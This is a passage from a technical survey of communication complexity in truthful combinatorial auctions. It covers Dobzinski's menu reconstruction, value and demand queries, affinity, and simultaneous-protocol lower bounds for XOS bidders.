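Suppose Alice and Carol each hold a set drawn from l known elements, and no possible set of Alice's shares more than one element with any possible set of Carol's. This is another form of the network game from the introduction to communication complexity. Two elements are linked if some possible set of Alice's contains both. All the elements in Alice's actual set are therefore linked to one another. No two elements in Carol's set are linked, because some possible set of Alice's would then share both with it. The halving conversation from the introduction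 finds the common element, if there is one, with order (log l)² bits.

*New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (2015) uses the same translation in a different setting, where the elements are non-overlapping rectangles that cover all the inputs on which a function equals 1. Alice's input determines a set of linked rectangles, and Bob's input determines a set of unlinked ones. The two sets share a rectangle exactly when the function equals 1.

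Dobzinski extends the method to n players. Call y a companion of x for a player if some set that the player might hold contains both. With three players, each looks in their own set for an element whose companions make up at most 5/6 of the remaining elements, and names it if there is one. Any element common to all three sets must be a companion of the named element for the player who named it, so the players can discard all the others, which are at least 1/6 of the remaining elements.

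If nobody can name such an element, there is no common element. Suppose x were common to all three sets. For each player, the companions of x would then include more than 5/6 of the remaining elements, so more than half of these elements would be companions of x for all three players. At least one of them would be an element y other than x. Each player might then hold a set containing both x and y, which contradicts the assumption that the sets can share at most one element.

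With n players, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2n) instead of 5/6. The players need about n log l rounds and send about n log l bits in each, for a total of order n²(log l)². Dobzinski's lemma gives the total as n² log l, but Dobzinski and Ron (2020) give the version with the squared logarithm in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*. For two players, Pabbaraju (2026) proved in *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* that some networks require order (log l)² bits, which removed the last doubly logarithmic factors from an earlier bound. Correcting the lemma does not affect menu reconstruction, since the total is still polynomial.

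The method for one intersection extends to sets that can share several elements, for example up to three. The players first treat each triple of elements as a single new element, which a player holds if their set contains all three. Sets that share exactly three elements have exactly one triple in common, so the players can use the method for one intersection to look for it. If they find no common triple, every combination of sets still compatible with their messages shares at most two elements. They then repeat the process with pairs, and then with single elements.

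For up to z intersections, there are at most l^z groups of z elements. The logarithm of this number is z log l, so the total communication is at most of order z³n²(log l)². More efficient methods exist for two players. Karchmer, Newman and colleagues proved a bound of order z²(log l)² in *Non-deterministic communication complexity with few witnesses*, and Grolmusz and Tardos reduced it to order z(log l)² in *A Note on Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity with Few Witnesses*.

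In menu reconstruction, z is at most 8 ln N, which is proportional to tax(A), and log₂ l is at most m + price(A). The disjointness problem may have exponentially many elements, but the bidders can solve it with a number of bits polynomial in these quantities.

### Finding the price of one bundle

The reconstruction theorem is useful only if the bidders can find individual prices with little communication. Dobzinski proved that price(A) ≤ cc(A) whenever the auction accepts additive valuations.

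To find the price of a bundle S on Bob's menu, the other bidders run the auction with an imaginary Bob. This Bob has an additive valuation in which each item of S is worth 3B and every other item is worth 0, where B is at least as large as any finite price on his possible menus. Everyone knows this valuation, so one of the other bidders can send the imaginary Bob's messages. Let T be the bundle that the imaginary Bob wins.

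Suppose T contains every item in S. Bob then values S and T equally. S cannot cost more than T, because the menu is monotone, and it cannot cost less, because Bob would then prefer S. So Bob's payment for T is also the price of S.

Now suppose T lacks at least one item from S. Bob's profit is then at most 3B(|S| − 1). If S were for sale at a finite price, buying it would give him a profit of at least 3B|S| − B, which is at least 2B more. He would have chosen S instead of T, so the price of S must be infinite. In both cases, one run of the auction is enough.

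In the VCG example with Carol, item a costs Bob 3. If no price on Bob's menus exceeds 10, the imaginary Bob values a at 30 and b at 0. He wins a and pays 3, so Alice and Carol learn the price of a on the real Bob's menu.

The bound also holds for gross substitutes auctions, because additive valuations are gross substitutes. Identifying the whole menu in a gross substitutes VCG auction therefore takes a lot of communication, even though finding any single price takes little.

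Dobzinski asked whether price(A) is always at most polynomial in cc(A), even when a mechanism does not accept additive valuations. Dobzinski and Ron showed that it is not. In their example, which is not an auction, Alice holds a number j between 1 and k, while Bob and Carol each hold a string of k bits. The mechanism rewards Bob if Carol's j-th bit is 1 and rewards Carol if Bob's j-th bit is 1. Nobody pays anything. Alice is indifferent to the outcome, and neither Bob nor Carol can affect their own reward, so nobody can gain by lying.

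With k = 1,024, the mechanism needs only 12 bits. Alice sends j in 10 bits, and Bob and Carol reply with one bit each. But computing the price on Alice's menu of the outcome that rewards both Bob and Carol means solving disjointness on 1,024 elements. This price is 0 if Alice can bring about the outcome with some j and infinite if she cannot, and she can do so exactly when the two strings have a 1 in the same position.

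Dobzinski and Ron traced the difficulty to deciding whether an outcome is available at all. Once the other players know that an outcome is available, any transcript of the mechanism that leads to it and is compatible with their valuations reveals its price. An argument based on disjointness with a single intersection shows that these players can find the price with communication polynomial in cc(A) and n. An auction with additive valuations avoids the problem because a high enough bid for a bundle either wins it or shows that it is not for sale.

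### The full characterisation

For any auction A that is truthful for general valuations, Dobzinski's results combine to give

(tax(A) + price(A) + tie(A))/3 ≤ cc(A) ≤ poly(tax(A), price(A), tie(A), m, n),

where "poly" stands for some polynomial. The lower bound holds because none of the three quantities exceeds cc(A). For the upper bound, the bidders reconstruct every menu and then use tie(A) bits to determine the allocation, and the menus give the payments.

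The upper bound holds for every class of valuations, but for VCG with gross substitutes bidders it is far from tight and the lower bound fails.

For general valuations, finding a bidder's entire menu therefore takes communication at most polynomial in cc(A), m and n, even though the menu may contain exponentially many different prices. Ron and colleagues explain informally that, in rich enough settings, the bidders might as well run the auction by learning one bidder's whole menu and then giving that bidder a favourite bundle from it.

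All three quantities are necessary. The free-item auction shows that tie(A) can be exponential while the other two are 0. Dobzinski constructed similar auctions for the other two quantities.

In the auction that shows the need for tax(A), Alice again receives nothing. Bob can buy any half-sized bundle that Alice values at 1 or more for a price of 1, and he gets the one he values most, or the first alphabetically if several tie. Alice can reveal any single price with one bit, and once Bob knows his menu he can announce his bundle with m bits. But suppose Alice values the half-sized bundles on her private list at 1, while Bob values those on his list at 2 and the rest at 0. Bob can make a profit exactly when the lists overlap, so running the auction solves disjointness.

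The auction that shows the need for price(A) has three bidders, and only Carol can receive anything. She can buy item a for 1 if some half-sized bundle is worth exactly 1 to both Alice and Bob, and for 2 otherwise. Carol has only two possible menus, and once everyone knows which one she faces, she needs one bit to announce whether she buys. But if she values a at 5, she always buys it, and her payment reveals whether such a bundle exists.

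The table gives the costs in bits for 30 items, where "huge" means at least 155,117,520.

| Auction | tax(A) | price(A) | tie(A) | cc(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gets a or b for free | 0 | 0 | Huge | Huge |
| Bob buys a half-sized bundle | Huge | 1 | At most 30 | Huge |
| Carol buys a for 1 or 2 | 1 | Huge | 1 | Huge |

Dobzinski summarises the theory by saying that taxation complexity "essentially equals" communication complexity and that the exceptions are pathological. "Pathological" fairly describes the free-item auction, whose tie-breaking rule serves no purpose. But other tie-breaking rules are necessary. When two VCG bidders are both indifferent between the same two items, for instance, the rule has to prevent them from taking the same one.

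For two bidders with general valuations, Dobzinski shows that ties can be removed by adding a small amount to the value of each bundle. If each amount is chosen at random from L possibilities, the chance that two particular bundles give exactly the same profit on a given menu is at most 1/L. There are fewer than 2^(2m) pairs of bundles and at most 2^tax(A) menus, so if L is larger than 2^(2m + tax(A)), some choice of amounts leaves no ties on any menu. This requires about 2m + tax(A) extra bits of precision and reduces welfare by an arbitrarily small amount.

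"Essentially equal" also allows for large polynomial factors. With the corrected bound for disjointness, the steps above reconstruct one menu in order

tax(A)⁴ · m · n² · (m + price(A))²

bits. Suppose there are four bidders, three of whom take part in the search, and that m, tax(A) and price(A) are all 30. Using 3 for n and ignoring constants, this comes to about 790 billion bits. The bidders could find every price on the menu separately for about 32 billion. If all three quantities rise to 100, reconstruction takes about 4 × 10^15 bits, compared with about 10^32 for finding every price.

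## 2011 to 2016: Mechanisms that may only ask for values or favourite bundles

The protocols so far let bidders send any message, including the index of a menu on a public list. In many auctions in the literature, the auctioneer can only ask bidders questions of a fixed kind, and complexity is measured by the number of questions.

In a **value query**, the auctioneer names a bundle S and the bidder replies with v(S). In a **demand query**, the auctioneer names a price for each item and the bidder replies with the bundle they would buy, meaning one that maximises v(S) minus the total price of its items.

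Demand queries are the more powerful of the two, as Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) showed in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*. To learn how much value item b adds to item a, the auctioneer can set the price of item a to zero, price all the other items too high for the bidder to want them, and vary the price of b. The bidder buys b as long as its price is below the value it adds. If values have t bits, about t such queries find that added value. Repeating this item by item gives the value of any bundle in at most mt demand queries.

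Replacing one demand query with value queries can take exponentially many of them. Suppose a bidder values each of 30 items at 2, except that one hidden bundle of 15 items is worth 32 instead of 30. If every item is priced at 2.10, the hidden bundle brings a profit of 0.50 and every other purchase loses money, so one demand query reveals it. With value queries, the auctioneer must in the worst case ask about all but one of the 155,117,520 bundles of 15 items.

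This difference affects welfare even when nobody lies. For general valuations, Blumrosen and Nisan's demand-query auction comes within a factor of order √m of the optimum, which is as good as unrestricted communication allows. With polynomially many value queries, no auction can do better than order m/log m. Suppose each of k bidders has a secret set of m/k items, and values a bundle at 1 if it contains the secret set or more than half of all the items, and at 0 otherwise. If the secret sets partition the items, welfare can be k. But a bundle of at most half the items contains a random secret set with probability at most 2^(−m/k), so the auctioneer needs about 2^(m/k) value queries to discover that welfare above 1 is possible.

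The best deterministic truthful mechanism for general valuations also guarantees an approximation ratio of order m/log m, and Qiu points out that it can work with value queries alone. Requiring truthfulness in this setting therefore worsens the ratio by at most a constant factor. The loss is much larger for submodular bidders, and the proof depends on the length of the menus.

### One buyer and one menu

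Hart and Nisan (2013) studied menu size in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, where a seller tries to maximize revenue from a single buyer. The buyer's values are additive, and the seller knows only their probability distribution. Because there are no other bidders to influence the prices, a truthful mechanism is one fixed menu. Each entry gives a price and the probability of receiving each good, and the menu size is the number of entries, not counting the option of taking nothing and paying nothing.

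Suppose that with probability 100/101 the buyer wants only the first good and values it at 1, and with probability 1/101 the buyer wants only the second and values it at 100. The best single offer is both goods together for 1, which earns 1. A menu that lists the first good for 1 and the second for 100 earns 200/101 on average, or about 1.98.

A menu with L entries earns at most L times as much as the best single offer. If the seller removed all the entries but one, everyone who used to choose that entry would still want it, so it would earn at least as much as before. Each entry therefore contributes no more than the best single offer could earn. Hart and Nisan also constructed distributions, with only two goods, on which long menus of lotteries earn arbitrarily many times as much as the best single offer, so no fixed limit on menu size guarantees any positive fraction of the optimal revenue.

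The construction needs values that are correlated and spread over an enormous range. Selling two goods separately earns at least 62% of the optimal revenue when their values are independent. When all values lie between two fixed positive numbers, a menu of limited size can come as close to the optimum as the seller likes.

Menu size is a crude measure of complexity. A seller who prices k goods separately sets only k prices, but the menu has 2^k − 1 entries, one for each combination the buyer can pick. Hart and Nisan therefore added a second measure, under which the buyer can take several entries at once and separate selling has size k. Rubinstein, in *The Complexity of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, argues that no single definition of "simple" suits every market.

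A buyer who knows the menu can name one of its L entries with about log₂ L bits, but an auctioneer who can only ask for values has to go through the entries one at a time.

### Every bundle on offer needs a question

In an auction with several bidders, each bidder can face many menus. The **menu complexity** mc(A) of a mechanism A is the largest number of bundles on any menu that A might show to any bidder. A bundle S counts as being on a menu only if every larger bundle that contains S costs strictly more, which excludes bundles that a bidder would receive only through an odd tie-breaking rule. The full set of items counts if its price is finite.

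Let val(A) be the number of value queries that A needs in the worst case. If A uses only value queries and is truthful for general valuations, then

mc(A) ≤ val(A) + 2.

Dobzinski proves this with a bidder who values every bundle on the longest menu at exactly its price, and values bundles that are not for sale above every finite price on the menu. The bidder's profit is 0 whatever they win. Call the winning bundle W, and let S be any other non-empty bundle on the menu. If the auctioneer never asks about S, the bidder's value for S could be slightly higher without changing any answer. The valuation would still be valid, because every larger bundle is worth strictly more than S. The auction would still award W, for a profit of 0, even though S would bring a positive profit, which contradicts the taxation principle. The auctioneer must therefore ask about every bundle on the menu except W and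 the empty bundle.

Bob's menu in the earlier VCG example lists all four bundles: the empty one, a at 2, b at 1, and both at 4. Suppose that Bob values each bundle at its price and wins a.

| Bundle | Price and value | Does the auctioneer have to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No, its value is always 0 |
| a | 2 | No, Bob wins it anyway |
| b | 1 | Yes, it might be worth 1.5 |
| Both | 4 | Yes, it might be worth 4.5 |

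If b alone also cost 4, it would not count as on the menu. Bob's value for b could not rise above 4 unless his value for the pair rose too, so asking about the pair would be enough.

Menu complexity and taxation complexity can differ greatly. When a seller offers Bob 30 items at a fixed price of 1 each, the taxation complexity is 0, but the menu contains 2^30 bundles. Finding his favourite bundle takes at least 1,073,741,822 value queries, but only one demand query.

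### Good welfare for submodular bidders needs long menus

The test bidder in this proof may have any valuation, so the theorem does not cover auctions that are truthful only for submodular bidders. Dobzinski had already covered these in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, which he released in 2010 and presented in 2011. An algorithm that ignores incentives can achieve 1 − 1/e of the optimum for submodular bidders with polynomially many value queries. Dobzinski proved that a truthful mechanism needs exponentially many value queries to come within a factor of m^(1/2−ε), for any constant ε > 0. This bound is nearly tight, since the 2005 mechanism of Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira comes within a factor of 2√m with m + 1 value queries per bidder.

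Instead of trying to classify all truthful mechanisms, Dobzinski started from the taxation principle.

Let each of n bidders independently value each item at 1 with probability 1/n and at 1/m³ otherwise. At least about 63% of the items are worth 1 to some bidder, so the optimum is at least about 0.63m. Bidder i's menu depends only on the other bidders' valuations, so it is independent of which items bidder i values at 1. On average, bidder i values only one in n of the items in any given bundle at 1, and a short menu is very unlikely to contain a bundle that does much better than this. If every menu were short, total welfare would therefore be only of order m/n. So an auction that guarantees a fraction 10/n of the optimum must sometimes offer a bidder a menu of at least e^(m/n²)/(10n²) bundles.

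A long menu can still be easy to search, so the second half of the proof looks for a part of it that is not. Dobzinski groups the bundles by size and by price, in steps of 1/m⁵, and keeps the largest group. With m sizes and m⁶ price steps, this reduces the number of bundles by a factor of at most m⁷. (The paper counts m⁶ groups, which makes no difference to the exponential bound.)

He then picks a bundle S* from the group and gives bidder i a submodular valuation that hides it. S* has a very high value, and the other bundles in the group are worth 1/m⁴ less. A larger bundle that contains one of the group is worth the same as S*, and every other bundle falls short by more than any price in the group. S* is the best purchase:

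- Another bundle in the group is worth 1/m⁴ less and can be at most 1/m⁵ cheaper.
- A larger bundle is worth no more than S* but costs more. The bidders in the first half of the proof gain at least 1/m³ from every extra item, so they would never have chosen a bundle in the group if a larger one had cost less than 1/m³ extra.

A truthful auction must therefore give S* to bidder i, but each value query tests only one candidate for S*. With a million items and 50 bidders, guaranteeing even a fifth of the optimum takes more than 10^127 value queries.

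The bound also holds for universally truthful mechanisms. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012) reports a weaker bound for mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, which need exponentially many value queries to do better than a factor of m^γ, for some constant γ > 0.

### Why demand queries escape the bound

If every item cost 1, the bidder in this proof would buy S*, so one demand query would find it. The argument therefore gives no bound for auctions that use demand queries.

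Posted-price mechanisms take advantage of this. Their item prices put exponentially many bundles on the menu, and each bidder picks one by answering a single demand query. Ron and colleagues note that this is how the randomised mechanisms with factors such as (log log m)² "break" the value-query bounds. Deterministic mechanisms have not benefited in the same way. In the 2010 paper, Dobzinski asked whether one could come within a factor of m^(1/2−ε) of the optimum using polynomially many demand queries, and the question is still open.

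Feige and Jozeph (2014), in *Demand Queries with Preprocessing*, note that answering a demand query for a submodular valuation is NP-hard, even approximately. A posted-price auction can therefore use very few queries and still require each bidder to solve an intractable problem.

Demand queries are also weaker than unrestricted communication. In *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, Nisan and Segal (2004) found a class of valuations for which finding an efficient allocation takes exponentially more communication when bidders may only answer demand queries, even if the auctioneer can set a separate price for every bundle.

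### Learning a menu from value queries

Dobzinski's 2016 paper also proposes a value-query version of menu reconstruction. Let price^val(A) and tie^val(A) be the counterparts of price(A) and tie(A), counted in value queries instead of bits. For mechanisms that are truthful for general valuations, the paper states that

(mc(A) + price^val(A) + tie^val(A))/3 ≤ val(A) ≤ poly(mc(A), price^val(A), tie^val(A), m, n).

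The lower bound follows from the results above, up to a small additive constant. The upper bound requires that a short menu can be found with few queries to the other bidders' valuations.

To find one bundle on the menu, the auctioneer starts with any bundle and keeps adding items that leave the price unchanged, until every further item would raise it. To find all the bundles on the menu, Dobzinski begins with price 0 and works upwards. At each price p, a recursive search adds items one by one to find bundles that cost at most p but would cost more with any item added. Once the menu is complete, the auctioneer asks the remaining bidder to value each bundle on it.

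The recursive search can take far longer than the paper calculates. The calculation assumes that every branch ends at a bundle of the kind the search is looking for or at one that costs more than p, but a branch can also run out of items to add. If every bundle is free, for example, the menu contains only the full set of items, yet the search visits all 2^m bundles.

A better search would not always help, because the hard part is making sure that no bundle is missing. In one example, 60 items are divided into 30 pairs. Bob can have any bundle for free if it leaves out at least one whole pair, and other bundles cost 1. There may be one exception, a free bundle T with exactly one item from each pair. Alice receives nothing. She values every item at 2, and if T exists, she values it at 1 more than the total value of its items.

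Bob's menu never has more than 32 bundles, and one value query to Alice reveals any one price. But there are 2^30 candidates for T, and each query tests only one, so learning the menu can take more than a billion queries. Running the auction can take just as many. If Bob has value 0.9 for bundles that include at least one item from every pair and 0 for the rest, T is the only bundle that brings him a profit, so the auctioneer has to find it.

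This example restricts Alice to a narrow class of valuations. If she could have any valuation, she might mark many bundles in this way, and the menu would no longer be short. So the printed argument does not prove the upper bound for general valuations, though the bound may still be true.

### Affinity

For demand queries, the number of bundles on a menu is the wrong measure, since one query can search an exponentially long price list. Dobzinski instead counts how many simple lists it takes to describe the menu. Each list has an entry fee r and a price for every item, and the menu charges the lowest total on any list:

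π(S) = min over k of [ rₖ + (sum of the prices on list k of the items in S) ].

The **affinity** aff(A) is the largest number of lists that any menu in A needs. Fees and prices cannot be negative but can be infinite. The bidder can always take nothing and pay 0.

If a and b cost 2 each and 3 together, one list is enough, with an entry fee of 1 and a price of 1 per item. Bob's VCG menu prices a at 2, b at 1 and both at 4. The pair costs more than the two items separately, which no single list can describe. Two lists without entry fees can describe this menu, one charging 2 for each item and the other charging 3 for a and 1 for b.

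When the auctioneer knows the lists, one demand query per list is enough to find a favourite bundle. The bidder names their favourite at each list's item prices, and the auctioneer subtracts the entry fees and compares the profits.

Conversely, an auction that uses few demand queries must have menus with low affinity. Suppose again that the bidder's values equal the menu prices, and for simplicity that all these prices are finite. Each demand query offers item prices, and the bidder's best profit at those prices is some r ≥ 0. No bundle S gives a profit above r, so π(S) is at most r plus the item prices of S. Each query therefore gives a list, with r as its entry fee, that prices every bundle at or above its menu price.

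If every list charged more than π(S) for some bundle S, a slight rise in the bidder's value for S would not change any answer. The auction would then miss a profitable sale, as in the proof for value queries. So at least one list must charge exactly π(S). If the value of S could not rise alone because a larger bundle has the same price, the list that charges exactly that price for the larger bundle also charges it for S.

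Dobzinski states the result as aff(A) ≤ dem(A), where dem(A) is the number of demand queries, but the bundle the test bidder already wins can require one extra list. For example, an auction that always gives Bob everything for free makes no queries, but describing its menu takes one list.

A proof that good truthful auctions need high affinity would thus show that they need many demand queries. There are few other methods for proving such bounds. *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (2026) develops one for auctions with few rounds, and says that earlier approaches all relied on stronger or less precise models. Good randomised mechanisms do not need high affinity. Dobzinski's mechanism with factor √(log m) has affinity 1, and he asked whether another with affinity 1 could do substantially better. Assadi and colleagues later showed that one can. Their mechanism has factor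 (log log m)², and it also has affinity 1 because, like Dobzinski's, it offers each bidder a single list of item prices.

### An easy choice from a menu that is hard to learn

A menu can have low affinity and still be hard to discover. In Dobzinski's counterexample, Bob can buy any bundle for 1 per item, except for one secret bundle T. T contains half the items and costs an extra 1/2. Alice receives nothing, but her valuation determines T. She values bundles with more than half the items at 1, T at 1/4 and everything else at 0.

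One value query to Alice can check whether a given bundle is T. Finding T with demand queries is much harder. Alice will name T only if each item in it costs at most 1/4 and each other item costs at least 3/4. If an item in T cost more, she would make a loss, and if another item cost less, she would add it to get the higher value of 1. At most one bundle can meet both conditions at any given set of prices, so each demand query tests a single candidate. With 30 items, learning Bob's menu can take 155,117,519 queries.

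Finding Bob's favourite bundle is still easy. The auctioneer asks what he would buy if every item cost 1, then asks Alice whether his answer is T. If his answer is not T, it is also his favourite on the real menu, because that menu differs only in having a higher price for T.

If his answer is T, the auctioneer now knows the secret and can compare T with the alternatives using m more demand queries to Bob:

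- For each item in T, one query prices that item out of reach and leaves the others at 1. Together, these find his best bundle among those that do not contain all of T.
- For each item outside T, one query makes the items in T free, charges 1/2 for that outside item and leaves the rest at 1. Together, these find his best bundle among those that contain T and at least one other item.

With 30 items, this takes at most 31 demand queries to Bob and one value query to Alice. The auctioneer needs to know T only if Bob wants it, and in that case Bob's first answer reveals it. With unrestricted messages, Alice could announce T in 30 bits.

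Like the example with 30 pairs, this one restricts Alice's valuations, because with general valuations she could assign 1/4 to many bundles. Dobzinski did not know of an unconditional example in which both bidders have general valuations. He suggested a weaker version based on a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, in which learning the menu would mean reversing the function.

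## 2016 to 2020: The first welfare gap caused by truthfulness, for two bidders

In 2016 nobody had proved that requiring truthfulness lowers the welfare an auction can achieve when bidders may send whatever messages they like. By counting menus, Dobzinski could look for such a loss without reasoning about incentives. He showed how to turn a truthful auction for two bidders into a simultaneous protocol, in which each bidder sends one message to a referee without hearing from the other, and the referee allocates the items. If short simultaneous messages cannot achieve some level of welfare, then neither can a truthful auction with polynomial communication.

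### From a truthful auction to two messages

Let A be a truthful auction for Alice and Bob, and suppose for now that each always has a single favourite bundle. Alice sends the index of the menu π_B that her valuation creates for Bob, and Bob sends the index of the menu π_A that his valuation creates for Alice. This takes at most 2·tax(A) bits. In the earlier two-bidder protocol, Alice and Bob then named their favourite bundles, but here neither may send another message.

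The referee knows both menus but not which bundle Alice wants from hers, because she could have any of several valuations that produce π_B. So the referee lists all of these valuations, finds Alice's favourite bundle on π_A under each one, and gives her every item that appears in any of these bundles. Bob gets the rest.

Alice's true valuation is on the list, so she receives at least the bundle she would have won in A. Bob also receives at least the bundle he would have won in A, which we call T. If one of T's items went to Alice, some valuation v on the list would have a favourite bundle S that overlaps T. Suppose A were run with v in place of Alice's true valuation. Alice would still face π_A, which depends only on Bob, so she would win S. Bob would still face π_B, because v also creates that menu, so he would win T. A would then sell the same item twice, which is impossible. Since extra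 items never lower a bidder's value, welfare is at least as high as in A.

For example, suppose a seller offers Alice either item a or item b at a price of 1, and offers Bob item c at a price of 1. Each bidder has only one possible menu, so the messages contain no bits. The referee gives a and b to Alice and c to Bob, and no outcome of the auction is better.

The referee charges nothing, so the new protocol gives the bidders no reason to be honest. This doesn't matter, because the protocol is only used to prove lower bounds. For general and subadditive valuations, tax(A) is at most cc(A), so the two messages together are at most twice as long as the auction's longest transcript. For XOS valuations, Dobzinski's bound of m(cc(A) + 1) allows messages about m times longer, but their length is still polynomial if cc(A) is.

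### Removing ties with noise

Ties undermine this argument. If Alice and Bob both value a single item at 5, a second-price auction offers it to each of them for 5. Each is indifferent between winning and losing, so the two menus do not determine who wins. With ties in the proof, a bidder with valuation v would no longer be certain to win S, and Bob would no longer be certain to win T.

Dobzinski removes the ties with the same small random noise as before. Each bidder first adds a tiny amount to the value of a bundle for every item in it, so that larger bundles remain more valuable after the noise is added. The bidder then adds the noise and works out which menu to send. With L possible levels of noise, any given pair of bundles ties under a given menu with probability at most 1/L.

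If m = 3 and tax(A) = 5, there are 8 bundles, which form fewer than 2^6 = 64 pairs, and at most 2^5 = 32 menus. The chances of a tie, summed over all pairs and menus, total less than 2^11/L, so with more than 2,048 levels, some choice of noise leaves no ties on any menu. The exact number of pairs is 28, so 897 levels are enough. The bidders can agree in advance on a suitable choice of noise for every possible valuation, which keeps the protocol deterministic.

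The noise reduces welfare very little unless the values are tiny, in which case a bidder can scale them up first and include the scale factor in the message. The extra precision can create more menus, so tax(A) must be measured at the finer precision. Dobzinski's result assumes that the precision is high enough.

His proof is for general valuations, and he leaves the other classes to the reader. Those classes need some care because independent noise can push a valuation out of its class. For example, if two items are worth 1 each and 2 together, a little extra noise on the pair makes them complements, and the valuation is no longer XOS. The bidder can prevent this by first adding a small bonus that depends only on the number of items and grows by less with each additional item. If the noise is much smaller than these drops in growth, the bonus and the noise together form a submodular function,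 and adding a submodular function to an XOS valuation leaves it XOS.

### What bidders lose by speaking only once

The reduction is surprising because a conversation can usually use exponentially fewer bits than simultaneous messages. Suppose Alice holds a string of 1,024 bits, Bob holds a number j between 1 and 1,024, and they want to know Alice's j-th bit. In a conversation, Bob sends j in 10 bits and Alice replies with one. If they must speak at the same time, Alice does not know which bit matters. She needs a different message for every possible string, because Bob's number might point to a position where two strings differ, so she must send 1,024 bits.

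A truthful auction cannot benefit from back-and-forth communication in this way when valuations are rich. Apart from ties, Bob's messages can affect Alice's outcome only through her menu. He knows that menu before the auction starts, and the bound on tax(A) means that he can identify it with few bits. For gross substitutes bidders, neither the bound nor the conclusion holds. Two such bidders can find the exact optimum truthfully with polynomial communication, but Qiu proved that simultaneous protocols need exponential communication to guarantee more than 15/16 of the optimum.

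After the reduction, the obvious place to look for a gap was the case of two XOS bidders. If incentives are ignored, a protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee them 3/4 of the optimal welfare, and no such protocol can guarantee more. Two subadditive bidders could not have shown a gap, because even an interactive protocol with polynomial communication cannot guarantee more than 1/2, and a truthful second-price auction for the whole bundle already achieves that.

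### Simultaneous protocols can beat one half

Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2017) showed in *On Simultaneous Two-player Combinatorial Auctions* that simultaneous protocols can do better than 1/2. They had expected to prove the opposite, because earlier research had shown that no short summary of an XOS valuation lets a referee estimate the value of every bundle, even very roughly.

They studied binary XOS valuations, in which each clause is a set of items and a bundle is worth the largest number of its items that belong to a single clause. The maximum welfare is the largest value of |A ∪ B|, where A is one of Alice's clauses and B is one of Bob's. If the referee gives Alice exactly the items in one of her clauses, C, and gives Bob the rest, welfare is at least |C ∪ B| for every clause B of Bob's. The referee needs no message from Bob to do this, as long as Alice picks a good clause.

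Her largest clause may be a poor choice. Suppose Alice's clauses are items 1 to 50 and items 51 to 99, while Bob's only clause is items 1 to 50. Sending the larger clause produces a welfare of 50, when 99 is possible. So Alice should choose at random from clauses that are both large and different from one another. Let xⱼ be the probability that her chosen clause contains item j. She sets her probabilities to maximise

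sum over all items j of (xⱼ − xⱼ²/2).

The first term favours large clauses, and the second penalises relying on the same items too often. In the example, she sends the first clause with probability 50/99, and the expected welfare is about 74.25, almost exactly 3/4 of the optimum.

A short calculation shows that this rule guarantees 3/4 for any binary XOS valuations. Let A and B be the clauses with the largest union. Moving a little probability towards A cannot improve Alice's score, and working out the slope of the score in that direction gives

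sum over j in A of (1 − xⱼ)² ≤ sum over j outside A of xⱼ(1 − xⱼ).

On the right, each item of B contributes at most 1/4, and each item in neither clause contributes at most xⱼ. So the sum of xⱼ over the items in neither clause is at least the left-hand side minus |B|/4. Expected welfare is at least |B| plus the sum of xⱼ over all items outside B. Substituting the previous bound, this is at least

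¾|B| + sum over j in A but not in B of (xⱼ + (1 − xⱼ)²).

Each term in the sum equals 1 − xⱼ + xⱼ², which is never less than 3/4, so expected welfare is at least ¾|A ∪ B|.

In Braverman and colleagues' version, Alice selects k clauses by this rule and sends one of them at random, which guarantees 3/4 − 1/k. She sends only m bits, however large k is. The group also found a deterministic protocol that works for all XOS valuations. Each bidder sends k clauses, chosen by a similar rule, and the referee uses the best pair. This guarantees 23/32 − 1/k, or nearly 0.719 for large k.

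These protocols are not truthful auctions, so they did not show that one could do as well. But they left very little room for a gap, because any lower bound from simultaneous protocols for two XOS bidders would have to lie between 23/32 and 3/4.

### Finding a good allocation without knowing its value

Braverman and colleagues did prove that simultaneous protocols are weaker than interactive ones at a related task, deciding how much welfare is possible. In their hard example, Alice knows a set S and Bob knows a set T. Each set contains half of the m items, and the two sets share m/3 items. Alice has exponentially many random clauses, each with m/3 items from S and m/6 from outside it. Bob's clauses are built the same way from T. Because S and T overlap more than independent random sets would, Alice's clauses also overlap more with Bob's. One of her clauses and one of his share about 7m/27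 items, slightly more than the m/4 expected of independent sets, and together cover about 20m/27.

The example may also contain a special pair of clauses, one for each bidder, that have no item in common and together cover all m items. Alice's special clause shares m/3 items with S, like all her others, so she cannot recognise it, and Bob has the same problem. They could find the special clauses easily if they first told each other S and T. But when they must send their messages simultaneously, deciding whether the special pair exists takes exponential communication, even for a randomised protocol that is right only slightly more than half the time. So no short simultaneous protocol can estimate the optimum to within a factor better than 20/27, which is 3/4 − 1/108.

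This bound does not carry over to truthful auctions, because Dobzinski's reduction produces a protocol that finds an allocation without necessarily revealing how good it is. The difference hardly matters in an interactive protocol, where the bidders can report their values for the allocation in one more round, but a simultaneous protocol has no such round. In this example, a good allocation is easy to find, because the referee can give Alice any of her ordinary clauses. If the special pair exists, Bob's special clause raises welfare to about 7m/9, more than 3/4 of the optimum. Otherwise, the allocation is already nearly optimal.

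### Two overlapping copies

*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) made finding the allocation hard as well. It placed two copies of the construction on the same items. A special pair now always exists in one copy or the other, so the optimum is always m. The goal was to make it possible to tell from any good allocation which copy contains the pair.

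The researchers correlated the two copies by dividing the items into blocks and specifying how many items each clause takes from each block. If the copies were unrelated, a clause of Alice's from the first and a clause of Bob's from the second would behave like independent random sets and cover 3m/4 items, so the referee could do well by combining them. The table shows how much a clause of Alice's and a clause of Bob's cover together in this construction, where "regular" means not special. The overlaps are averages, and large deviations are exponentially unlikely.

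| The two clauses | Overlap | Items covered |
|---|---|---|
| The special pair | 0 | m |
| One special, one regular from the same copy | 7m/30 | About 0.767m |
| One special, one regular from the other copy | 61m/240 | 179m/240, or about 0.746m |
| Both regular, from either copy | At least 51m/200 | At most 0.745m |

Only the pairs in the first two rows cover more than 179m/240 items, and in both rows the two clauses come from the special copy.

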